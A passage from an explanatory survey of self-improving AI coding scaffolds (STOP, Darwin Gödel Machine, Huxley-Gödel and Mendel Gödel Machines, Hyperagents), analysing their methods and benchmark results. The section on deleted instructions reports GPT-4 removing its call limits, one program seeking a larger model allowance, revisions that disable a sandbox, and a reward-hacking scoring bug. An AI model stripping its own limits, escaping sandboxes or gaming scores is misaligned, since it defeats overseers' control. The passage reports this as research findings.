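| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved program did better on all five tasks, although it gained only 1.5 points on quadratic assignment. This is good evidence that the program was not specialized for the puzzle it was selected on. It is weaker evidence about STOP in general, because the results come from one program that Zelikman and colleagues picked for its good performance.

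The source code of that program suggests a simple explanation for much of the gain. The seed improver samples one batch of candidates from GPT-4 at one temperature (the setting that controls how varied the model's replies are). The improved version samples three batches, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best candidate overall. It also includes a line meant to adjust the temperatures according to the scores, but the line has no effect because the loop has already fixed the list of temperatures it will use.

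More attempts alone could produce a large jump on a task like 3SAT. If each batch either solves the task completely or fails completely, and succeeds 21.2% of the time, at least one of three independent batches would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.212)³, or about 51%. The measured figure was 75.1%, so on this rough model the extra attempts account for a little over half of the gain, and the varied temperatures or some other change account for the rest. The improvement was real but a modest discovery, because both programs had the same limits and the better one used more of what it was allowed.

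### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

GPT-4 proposed many ways to organize the search, most of them found in optimization textbooks. The most common was *beam search*, which keeps a short list of the best solutions so far and tries to improve each one. It also often proposed *genetic algorithms*, which combine and randomly alter solutions over many generations. The better ones had the language model make the changes, but many changed random characters or joined halves of two programs at an arbitrary point, which would almost never produce a program that runs.

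Other proposals divided a program into functions and improved them one at a time. This helps because a single attempt rarely gets several independent parts all right, even if each part is right in some attempt. GPT-4 also suggested *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to escape a dead end, and *multi-armed bandit* methods, which divide effort between options that have worked and options that are still untested.

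Some of these ideas resemble scaffolds published after September 2021, when the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended. For instance, beam search over a model's attempts is similar to Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023. GPT-4 could not have copied that method from its training data, but the underlying algorithms are decades old. Zelikman and colleagues consider it new to apply known techniques to language-model scaffolds automatically, but they regard the creativity of any one proposal as a matter of judgment.

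A proposal also has to work as code. One published example, produced after ten rounds, is meant to keep the three best solutions and build on them. However, it writes its request to GPT-4 only once, before the search begins, using the original solution. It repeats that text in every later request, so it never sends GPT-4 the three saved solutions. They affect only how many replies the program asks for and which solution it returns. This is closer to repeated sampling than to the search described in the program's comments. Readers who judged STOP by the names of its strategies would overestimate what its programs do.

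The changes tended to get smaller over the rounds. Later edits mostly refined the existing method, for example by storing scores to avoid recomputing them or by adding a schedule for the temperature. There were exceptions, such as the ten-round program's alternation between cautious and adventurous requests, which first appeared in the seventh round.

### Why progress is not steady

STOP selects an improver for one skill and then relies on it for another. The meta-utility û(I_t) measures how well I_t improves solutions to the practice tasks. The next round depends on how well I_t improves improvers, which is the quantity

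û(I_t(û, I_t, L)).

Zelikman and colleagues expected a program that is good at improving code in general to be good at improving its own, but this is not always true. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing random pieces of text, with a small probability for each line. This often left a short parity solver undamaged, so the strategy looked harmless on the practice task. The improver has more lines, so the strategy was much more likely to break something when applied to the improver's own code.

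The appendix to the paper describes a score that would reward both skills. It uses a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program is scored on an ordinary task. On tails, the program first produces a successor, and the coin decides again whether to score the successor or to have it produce another. In the notation of the appendix, which uses programs M that need no starting solution and writes ũ for their average score on ordinary tasks,

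u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

The program and its successors run 1/λ times on average, which is two runs for a fair coin (λ = 0.5) and ten for λ = 0.1. The definition is sound even though it looks circular, just as a recursive program is sound if it eventually stops. STOP uses the plain meta-utility instead because it takes less computation.

Chance also makes progress uneven. The model's replies vary, so a mediocre improver can score well by luck and be selected. The seed improver never compares the new versions with the current one, so it can replace a program with a worse one. The ten-round program does make the comparison, because its list of best solutions starts with the one it was given. The score in a single run can therefore fall, even when the average over several runs rises. Zelikman and colleagues at first described the rise in GPT-4's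 mean score as monotonic, but changed the word to "consistently" in the final version.

### Instructions that the program deleted

STOP initially stated its limits on model calls and scoring in the seed improver's prompt, which was part of the code GPT-4 was revising. GPT-4 often removed these instructions in later rounds, giving "simplification" as the reason. When the limits were not strictly enforced, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that didn't scored higher, so the improver selected them. At least one proposed program tried to create a new connection to the model with a larger allowance.

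Zelikman and colleagues responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility, which an improver passes on to the model but cannot rewrite. However, GPT-4 may give less weight to a limit that is separate from the code it is editing. A program can also still exceed a written limit unless the fixed code that counts the calls stops it.

The deletions can be explained without assuming any intention to break the rules. If an instruction lowers the score and the system can edit it, a single careless revision in any round can remove it, and selection then favours the version without it. The same would apply to any safety rule that an agent stores in its own editable prompt, unless the evaluator penalizes its removal.

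A separate experiment measured how often GPT-4 proposed code that would bypass a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Zelikman and colleagues added a setting that kept the sandbox on and generated 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver with each of two models. They then searched the revisions for signs that the code would run outside the sandbox.

| Revisions that bypassed the sandbox (95% interval in brackets) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
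|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 0.42% (0.31 to 0.57) | 0.12% (0.07 to 0.21) |
| With a warning not to change the setting | 0.46% (0.35 to 0.61) | 0.17% (0.11 to 0.27) |

The warning did not help. The rates were slightly higher with it, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason for the change, and none of the plans the researchers read mentioned a harmful purpose.

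These figures count what the models wrote. Nobody ran the code, and some of the flagged lines might not execute if someone did. The figures also describe a first revision, before any selection. If bypassing the sandbox had made programs faster or raised their scores, later rounds could have made it more common, as happened with the limits on calls, but the experiment did not test this. Even a rate of 0.42%, or 42 programs in the sample of 10,000, matters in a system that generates thousands of programs.

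An early version of the scoring code accepted predictions in the wrong format and returned an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues class this as *reward hacking*, also known as *objective hacking*, in which the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

### What the authors do not claim

Zelikman and colleagues did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also did not prove that any edit was beneficial, as the theoretical Gödel machine would have to. They did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than experts' handwritten ones, and they thought it unlikely that the method would work consistently with any open model of the time. STOP also needs a task that a program can score quickly and with little computation, which excludes much useful work.

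The percentages date from 2023 and come from models several generations old, tested on small puzzles with strict time limits, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would do with the same loop. The sandbox rates in particular could now be higher or lower. Newer models write better code and might avoid the bugs in STOP's published programs, but a better model would not remove the mismatch between the skill STOP selects for and the skill it relies on, because the update rule causes it.

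STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so if a round replaces a good improver with a worse one, the next round has to start from the worse one. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that keeping a population might work better. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with its archive.

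## Coding agents that rewrite their own source code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every working agent it produces. It scores them on ordinary programming work, mostly fixing real software, instead of small puzzles like STOP's. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score will also be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a programming task.

### One round, step by step

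The archive starts with a single agent, the small one with a shell and a file tool. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, each round works as follows:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It sends a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. The record includes the parent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and the test results. o1 lists possible improvements, chooses one and describes it as a feature request.
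3. The parent receives the request and edits its own codebase. The edited version is the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does not run, or can no longer edit a codebase, the outer loop discards it.
5. A child that passes attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
6. The outer loop stores the child and its score, even if the child is worse than its parent.

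The stages save money, since testing one agent on 60 of these tasks costs about $350.

People wrote o1's instructions, which include some design advice, such as avoiding loops that could run forever and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool. The instructions also require improvements that would help with any project. This requirement matters because o1 sees the hidden tests and could pass their answers on to the child. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the edits and found no sign that it had done so.

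### Choosing a parent

Each agent *i* in the archive has a score α_i, the fraction of tasks it solved, and a number n_i of working children. The outer loop gives it the weight

w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(α_i − α_0))) × 1 / (1 + n_i),

with λ = 10 and α_0 = 0.5. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for poor agents to near 1 for excellent ones. It equals one half at the midpoint α_0, and λ sets how steep it is. The second factor reduces the weight as an agent has more children: to a half after one child, a third after two, and so on. The probability of choosing agent *i* is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

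Suppose one agent scores 0.50 and has four children, while another scores 0.40 and has none. The first has weight 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10, and the second has weight 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. If the archive held only these two, the outer loop would pick the lower-scoring agent 73% of the time.

No agent's weight reaches zero. An agent with no children and a score of 0.20 has a weight of 0.047, and an agent scoring 0.50 drops below that only after its tenth child. Because n_i counts only children that can still edit code, an agent's weight does not fall when its edits produce children that can't.

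Keeping weaker agents helped in the SWE-bench run. The best agent's ancestors include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### Children that can no longer edit code

In that run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) passed the basic check that they could still edit a codebase. The system used only one edit and a ten-task test on each child that failed.

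Self-modification risks such failures because the agent is changing the tools it works with. One edit in the winning line replaced the command that overwrote whole files with a more precise one. A bug in the new command would have left the child with only its shell for changing existing files, making it worse at both ordinary tasks and repairing itself.

### What the edits were

The starting agent's file tool could only display a whole file or overwrite it. One edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. The next replaced overwriting with a command that swaps one piece of text for another, but only if the old text appears exactly once. The agent wrote tests for both changes.

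Another edit handles long tasks in which the conversation outgrows the context window. The new code prompts the model to summarize everything except the last two messages, then tries again with the summary. Other changes let the agent make several attempts at a task, consider earlier attempts in later ones, and have another model choose the best solution.

The edits were useful but not flawless. Early in the winning line, the agent added a function that rejects work consisting only of test files. The function counts a file as a test only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This suits Django and Sphinx, the two projects that supplied the first 60 tasks, because both keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. The function would miss most test files in a project that keeps them in folders next to the code they test.

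### Results and ablations

After 80 rounds, the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the deliberately simple starting agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% with the same model on the same tasks. The DGM run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved the exercises. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

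The paper also reports *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 exercises used during the search, which is why the full system's score is higher than 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
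| Always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive (last row) had the clearest effect. The system made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, where it scored 14.0%, the same as the starting agent. A single poor edit became the basis for every later version. A variant that always returned to the best agent avoided most of that damage but still finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

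The ten-point gaps are uncertain, partly because the difference between 38% and 28% is only five of 50 exercises. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in the full system's run is unlikely to explain the gaps. However, each ablation has only one score, so its variation between runs is unknown.

The versions also ran for the same number of rounds but had unequal budgets. The full system cost $22,000 on SWE-bench, while two ablations cost about $10,000 each. In the first, the original agent made every edit, and in the second, the latest agent was always the one modified. The full system cost more partly because more of its children could still edit code and so went on to the expensive tests, compared with only 32.5% in each ablation. For $22,000, either ablation could have run for about twice as many rounds, though this might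 not have helped the first much, since its gains had already slowed early in the run.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues moved the best agents to new settings without further changes, because an agent that had adapted only to one model or one benchmark would do badly there.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
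| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench transferred well, probably because better file tools and repeated attempts help with almost any programming task. It scored almost as high on Polyglot as the agent developed there, and it gained 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

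The agent developed on Polyglot transferred poorly. With either Claude model, its advantage over the starting agent was about three exercises out of 225. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements generalize across models, although Zhang and colleagues cite them to support that claim. The choice of model mattered more than the scaffold here. Giving the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini raised its score to 32.0%, which is higher than the score reached after 80 rounds of self-modification.

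Transfer between programming languages was more successful. In another run, the DGM used only Python exercises during the search, and the resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent developed on all of them. It also easily beat Aider, a popular coding agent that people had been refining on Polyglot for about a year.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system developed at about the same time. It also stores earlier agents and their results, which the agent making an edit can read for ideas, but the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The DGM ablation that always modifies the best agent imitates this approach.

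The starting agent is more elaborate than the DGM's. It can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which it calls like tools. An "overseer" model checks the work every 30 seconds by default and can send advice or stop an agent that is stuck. All of these parts are editable.

"Best" here takes cost and speed into account as well as accuracy. With p for the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c for the cost in dollars and t for the time in seconds, the utility of an agent is

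U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

An agent that runs out of time gets half of this score. The formula rewards low cost and speed so heavily that an agent that gave up immediately at no cost would get 0.5, the same as one that solved the problem for $10 just inside the five-minute limit.

Over 15 rounds costing about $7,000 in total, the agent's score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. The drop in round 13 did no lasting harm because the system went back to the best agent so far for the next edit.

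The agents also became slightly faster and cheaper. Like the DGM, this system began with an agent that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself a more precise editing tool. It later added a tool that uses the structure of Python code to find where a name is defined.

Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster and cheaper editing. Their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, so part of the gain from 17% to 53% came from finishing on time. A test with a longer limit might have shown a smaller gain.

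Rewriting the scaffold helped little with difficult questions in mathematics and science. o3-mini alone scored 87% on one such test and 79% on another, while the complete starting agent, which could consult o3-mini, averaged 76% across the two. Later versions of the agent did only slightly better. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that adding crude reasoning steps interrupted a model already trained to reason. Similarly, in prompt optimization, new instructions added little to what a strong model could already do.

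The agent also had difficulty thinking of good new ideas. Early proposals strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, tended to produce variations on it. The DGM might avoid this problem because it has a wider choice of parents and can return to an agent from before the poor idea.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In both of these systems, the choice of parent has received more attention than the evidence behind each edit. The DGM shows o1 one failed attempt at one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that this wastes most of what the archive contains. Their system uses three kinds of edit, with names from genetics:

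- *Clonal mutation* works from one failure by one agent, as the DGM does.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares one agent's attempts at different tasks, to find a weakness that recurs.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares attempts at the same task by agents from different lines of descent. If one succeeded, the other studies the successful attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. It does not copy any code.

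The system picks at random among the kinds of edit for which the archive has suitable evidence. It also favours tasks that some earlier agent failed, so that different lines of descent attempt the same tasks and can be compared from existing records, without extra tests.

#### Why comparing failures might help

Liu and colleagues support the idea with a simple mathematical model. An agent consists of L parts, each of which is either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all k of the parts it depends on are right. If d parts are wrong, the chance of success is approximately

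((L − d) / L)^k.

With 100 parts, 20 of them wrong, and tasks that depend on five parts each, this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A failed task shows that at least one of the parts it depends on is faulty, but not which one. Suppose a task depends on five parts and exactly one is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only two parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and the editor's chance rises to one in two.

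The argument depends on the failures having a common cause. If they do not, the faulty part may not be among those the tasks share, and the comparison will identify the wrong part. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. In their simulations, they also set in advance how much more often a comparison leads to a correct fix. When they set this advantage to zero, the new kinds of edit made no difference. The simulations therefore show how much good comparisons would help, but only experiments with real agents can show whether a model makes good ones.

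#### Results

Those experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. The baseline was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM that scores a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. Both systems had 200 evaluations and made 24 new agents.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
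| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The lead on SWE-bench is three tasks out of 60, too few to mean much. The Polyglot result is stronger. The best agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 exercises, most of which were not in the set of 60, so the system had not merely adapted to that set. The same agent reached 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without further changes to its scaffold.

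The agent also improved on unfamiliar kinds of work. It scored 26.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent.

How much each new kind of edit contributed is less clear. The Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and to 74.6% without cross-lineage hybridization. The version without hybridization scored lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine (77.9%), even though it still had reaction-norm mutation. Either reaction-norm mutation lowers the score when used without hybridization, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of runs.

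### Why the scores cannot be ranked

All three systems report results on SWE-bench Verified, which invites a comparison that the numbers do not support.

| System | Main model | Tasks | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 200, in stages | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50, chosen at random | 17% | 53% |
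| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent scored higher than the best agents of the other two, mainly because it had a newer model. The other two shared a main model, but one had a five-minute limit and they attempted different tasks. The DGM's sample was also narrow, with about three quarters of its 200 tasks from Django, a tool for building websites, and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses 50 of these tasks for a later system, half from Django and half from Sphinx.

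Seemingly minor technical choices can also change a score. When Epoch AI changed the scaffold, test environments and token limits it used for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, models scored significantly higher.

A more reliable measure of progress is the gain over the starting agent on held-out tasks, averaged over several runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports this gain for two models, with each result averaged over twelve runs. It tests a method that predicts the value of an edit before running it, using the parent's score and a numerical summary of the edited text.

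| Held-out tasks | Model | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Prediction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short Python problems) | GPT-4o | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Polyglot | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Every gain is between about 4 and 8 points, much less than the headline figures from single runs. There may have been less to improve because the starting agent could already run tests and try again. The results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods, including the prediction method's lead over Huxley-Gödel selection. The gains from rewriting a scaffold therefore seem real, but a single run is weak evidence of which method is best.

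### Where SWE-bench stands now

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have almost no room left to improve. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 2026, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI were above 96%. All three used Mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold written by people. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original problems or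 fixes from memory.

These two findings make the newest scores hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, but a model that scores 97% fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. Memorization of the published fixes probably explains part of this.

The four problems that OpenAI uses to illustrate this kind of memorization are all among the DGM's 200. This overlap does not invalidate the DGM's result, partly because OpenAI tested newer models than the DGM used. Memorization could have raised the DGM's first and last scores, but it would not by itself explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the DGM's model was frozen and had memorized the same material throughout the run.

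Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the job well. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, including Sphinx, reviewed patches written by models and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI first recommended, has similar problems. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

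The current scores also help explain why self-rewriting agents can improve so much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45% of Liu and colleagues' 60 tasks with their starting agent and 75% with the best agent from the search. On Vals AI's leaderboard, a version of the same model scored 96.4% with Mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because the tasks and perhaps the model versions differ, but the gap is very large. The starting agent probably lowered the model's score, and 24 rounds of edits recovered only part of the loss.

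## Whether these systems get better at improving themselves

A rising benchmark score shows that a search is finding better agents, but the search itself may not be improving. Even a fixed program that tries edits and keeps the good ones produces a rising score as long as easy improvements remain. The older, more ambitious idea of self-improvement is that each version should be better than the last at producing its successor, so progress might even speed up.

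Testing this requires comparing improvement procedures as well as agents. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) count an updated procedure as better than the old one if, given the same starting agent, experience and budget, it produces an agent that scores higher on kinds of task the procedure has not seen. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends a control that continues the search with the improvement procedure frozen, so that any gain in the control comes from searching for longer.

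### Is coding skill the same as skill at self-improvement?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that coding scores reflect skill at self-modification. This assumption is narrower than it sounds, because in the DGM o1 diagnoses the failures and chooses what to change, and the agent only carries out the change.

The DGM did worse when the original agent made every edit, which gives the assumption some support, but the ablations compared single runs with unequal budgets.

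In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly. After each search, they recorded the highest score reached by any of each agent's descendants. To measure how well an agent's own score predicted this figure, they calculated the correlation between the two (1 for a perfect linear relationship, 0 for none).

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
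|---|---|---|
| Agent's own performance, in a Self-Improving Coding Agent search | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own performance, in a DGM search | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Performance of its other descendants, in a Huxley-Gödel Machine search | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring the correlations shows that an agent's own performance accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. An agent that programs well is therefore only slightly more likely than others to produce a high-scoring descendant.

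These correlations measure skill at self-improvement imperfectly. Each score comes from a limited number of tasks, so luck weakens the correlations. A child also inherits most of its parent's code, which strengthens the correlations because a strong parent would tend to have strong children even if it were no better than other agents at editing.

The higher figures for the Huxley-Gödel Machine also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues predicted the score of an agent's best descendant from the agent's other branches, excluding the branch that contained that descendant to avoid circularity. That information is available only once an agent has several descendants, and the figures come from a different search tree than those in the other two rows.

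### Scoring an agent by its descendants

In biology, a *clade* is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, chooses parents by the performance of their clades. Its target is an agent's *clade-metaproductivity*,

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ],

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and the maximum is over all the agents in a's clade when the search ends. An agent with a high CMP is likely to lead to an excellent agent eventually, whatever its own score.

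Nobody can know this figure during the search, so the program estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 8. A's clade has passed 12 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18 of 30. The DGM would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

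It chooses agents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's pass rate, then chooses the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so it sometimes chooses a little-tested agent over one with a higher estimate. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so later choices concentrate on the best clades.

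At each step, the program creates a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of tests so far. Otherwise, it gives an existing agent another task. With 800 tests, the tree grows to about 55 agents. If each agent got 60 tests, the same budget would cover only 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew CMP exactly could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that the Gödel machine's own search for proofs uses no resources. It gives a reason to target CMP, but no guarantee for a program that has only a rough estimate of it.

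In a comparison with the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the SWE-bench score from 40.0% to 56.7%, and the DGM raised it to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time (517 hours, compared with 1,231 for the DGM), partly because it runs tests and edits in parallel. In a larger run, its best agent scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, up from 34.8% for the starting agent.

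The twelve-run experiments by Darzi and colleagues give a little more support. Huxley-Gödel selection beat a method based on the parent's own score in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. However, the score-based method used most of its tests to fit a predictor, so it added only 24 agents during the search, compared with 144 or 176.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is better at finding agents that happen to have good descendants, but people wrote its new selection rule, and the rule stays fixed. Even a decisive win would therefore not show that the agents had learned to improve themselves.

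### Hyperagents

The DGM's assumption is harder to defend outside programming. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*, an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The system then needs a separate meta-agent to make the edits, and a fixed meta-agent limits how far the system can improve. Adding another agent to improve the meta-agent only moves the problem up a level, because the top agent is always fixed.

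A *hyperagent* avoids this regress because its meta-agent can edit itself as well as the task agent. In each round, the outer loop picks a parent from the archive. The parent's meta-agent receives the location of the code, the earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left, and it may change any part of the program. If the resulting child is later picked as a parent, its own version of the meta-agent makes the next edit.

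Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent had to write a reward function that would make the robot walk forward, and in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 rounds.

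| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta-agent making every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with its instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

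The zeros for paper review make the differences look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, although the model behind it could have made some correct predictions. The fixed meta-agent's median of zero means that most of its runs never got past this formatting problem. The comparison with the customized DGM is better evidence about later improvements, and the hyperagents' lead in that comparison was not statistically significant.

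The test for the robot task has no such obvious flaw. On that task, hyperagents learned to write reward functions that nearly always made the robot jump, while the customized DGM's often made it only stand tall. In programming, where the DGM's assumption is most plausible, an editable meta-agent made little difference. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a gain similar to the DGM's.

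### Measuring the improver with imp@k

To measure a meta-agent's skill separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define *improvement@k*, or imp@k. A meta-agent M starts from a task agent A and generates up to k new task agents, while M itself stays fixed. The best of them on the validation tasks is A*. Then

imp@k = score(A*) − score(A),

with both scores measured on held-out tasks. If A scores 0.10 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, M's imp@50 is 0.35.

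They used this measure to test whether skill at improving agents transfers to a new subject. The new task was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and it was scored by how often the grades matched those of experts. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it the most. A child's gain counted at 60% and a grandchild's at 36%, so agents that led to improvements quickly ranked higher.

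They then separated the two halves of each hyperagent by removing the edits to one half and keeping the edits to the other.

| Transferred to math grading | Lowest imp@50 in five runs | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best evidence so far that a self-rewriting agent can become a better improver comes from a test on math grading. All five meta-agents produced a useful grader without prior exposure to the task. The original meta-agent failed in most of its runs from either starting point. Agents from the customized DGM also failed to transfer, with a median imp@50 of zero.

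The starting score was again zero because of the output format, so fixing the format may account for a large part of each 0.6. Noticing and fixing such a fault is a real skill that the original meta-agent mostly lacked, but the experiment does not show that the transferred meta-agents would be better at improving a grader that already works. The measure also counts rounds, not computation, so a meta-agent that makes more model calls per round has an advantage.

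A longer experiment suggests that transfer mainly provides a head start. This time the meta-agents could keep editing themselves, for 200 rounds. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that improvements may accumulate from one run to the next. The result fits at least as well with both groups approaching the same limit, with the transferred group approaching it sooner.

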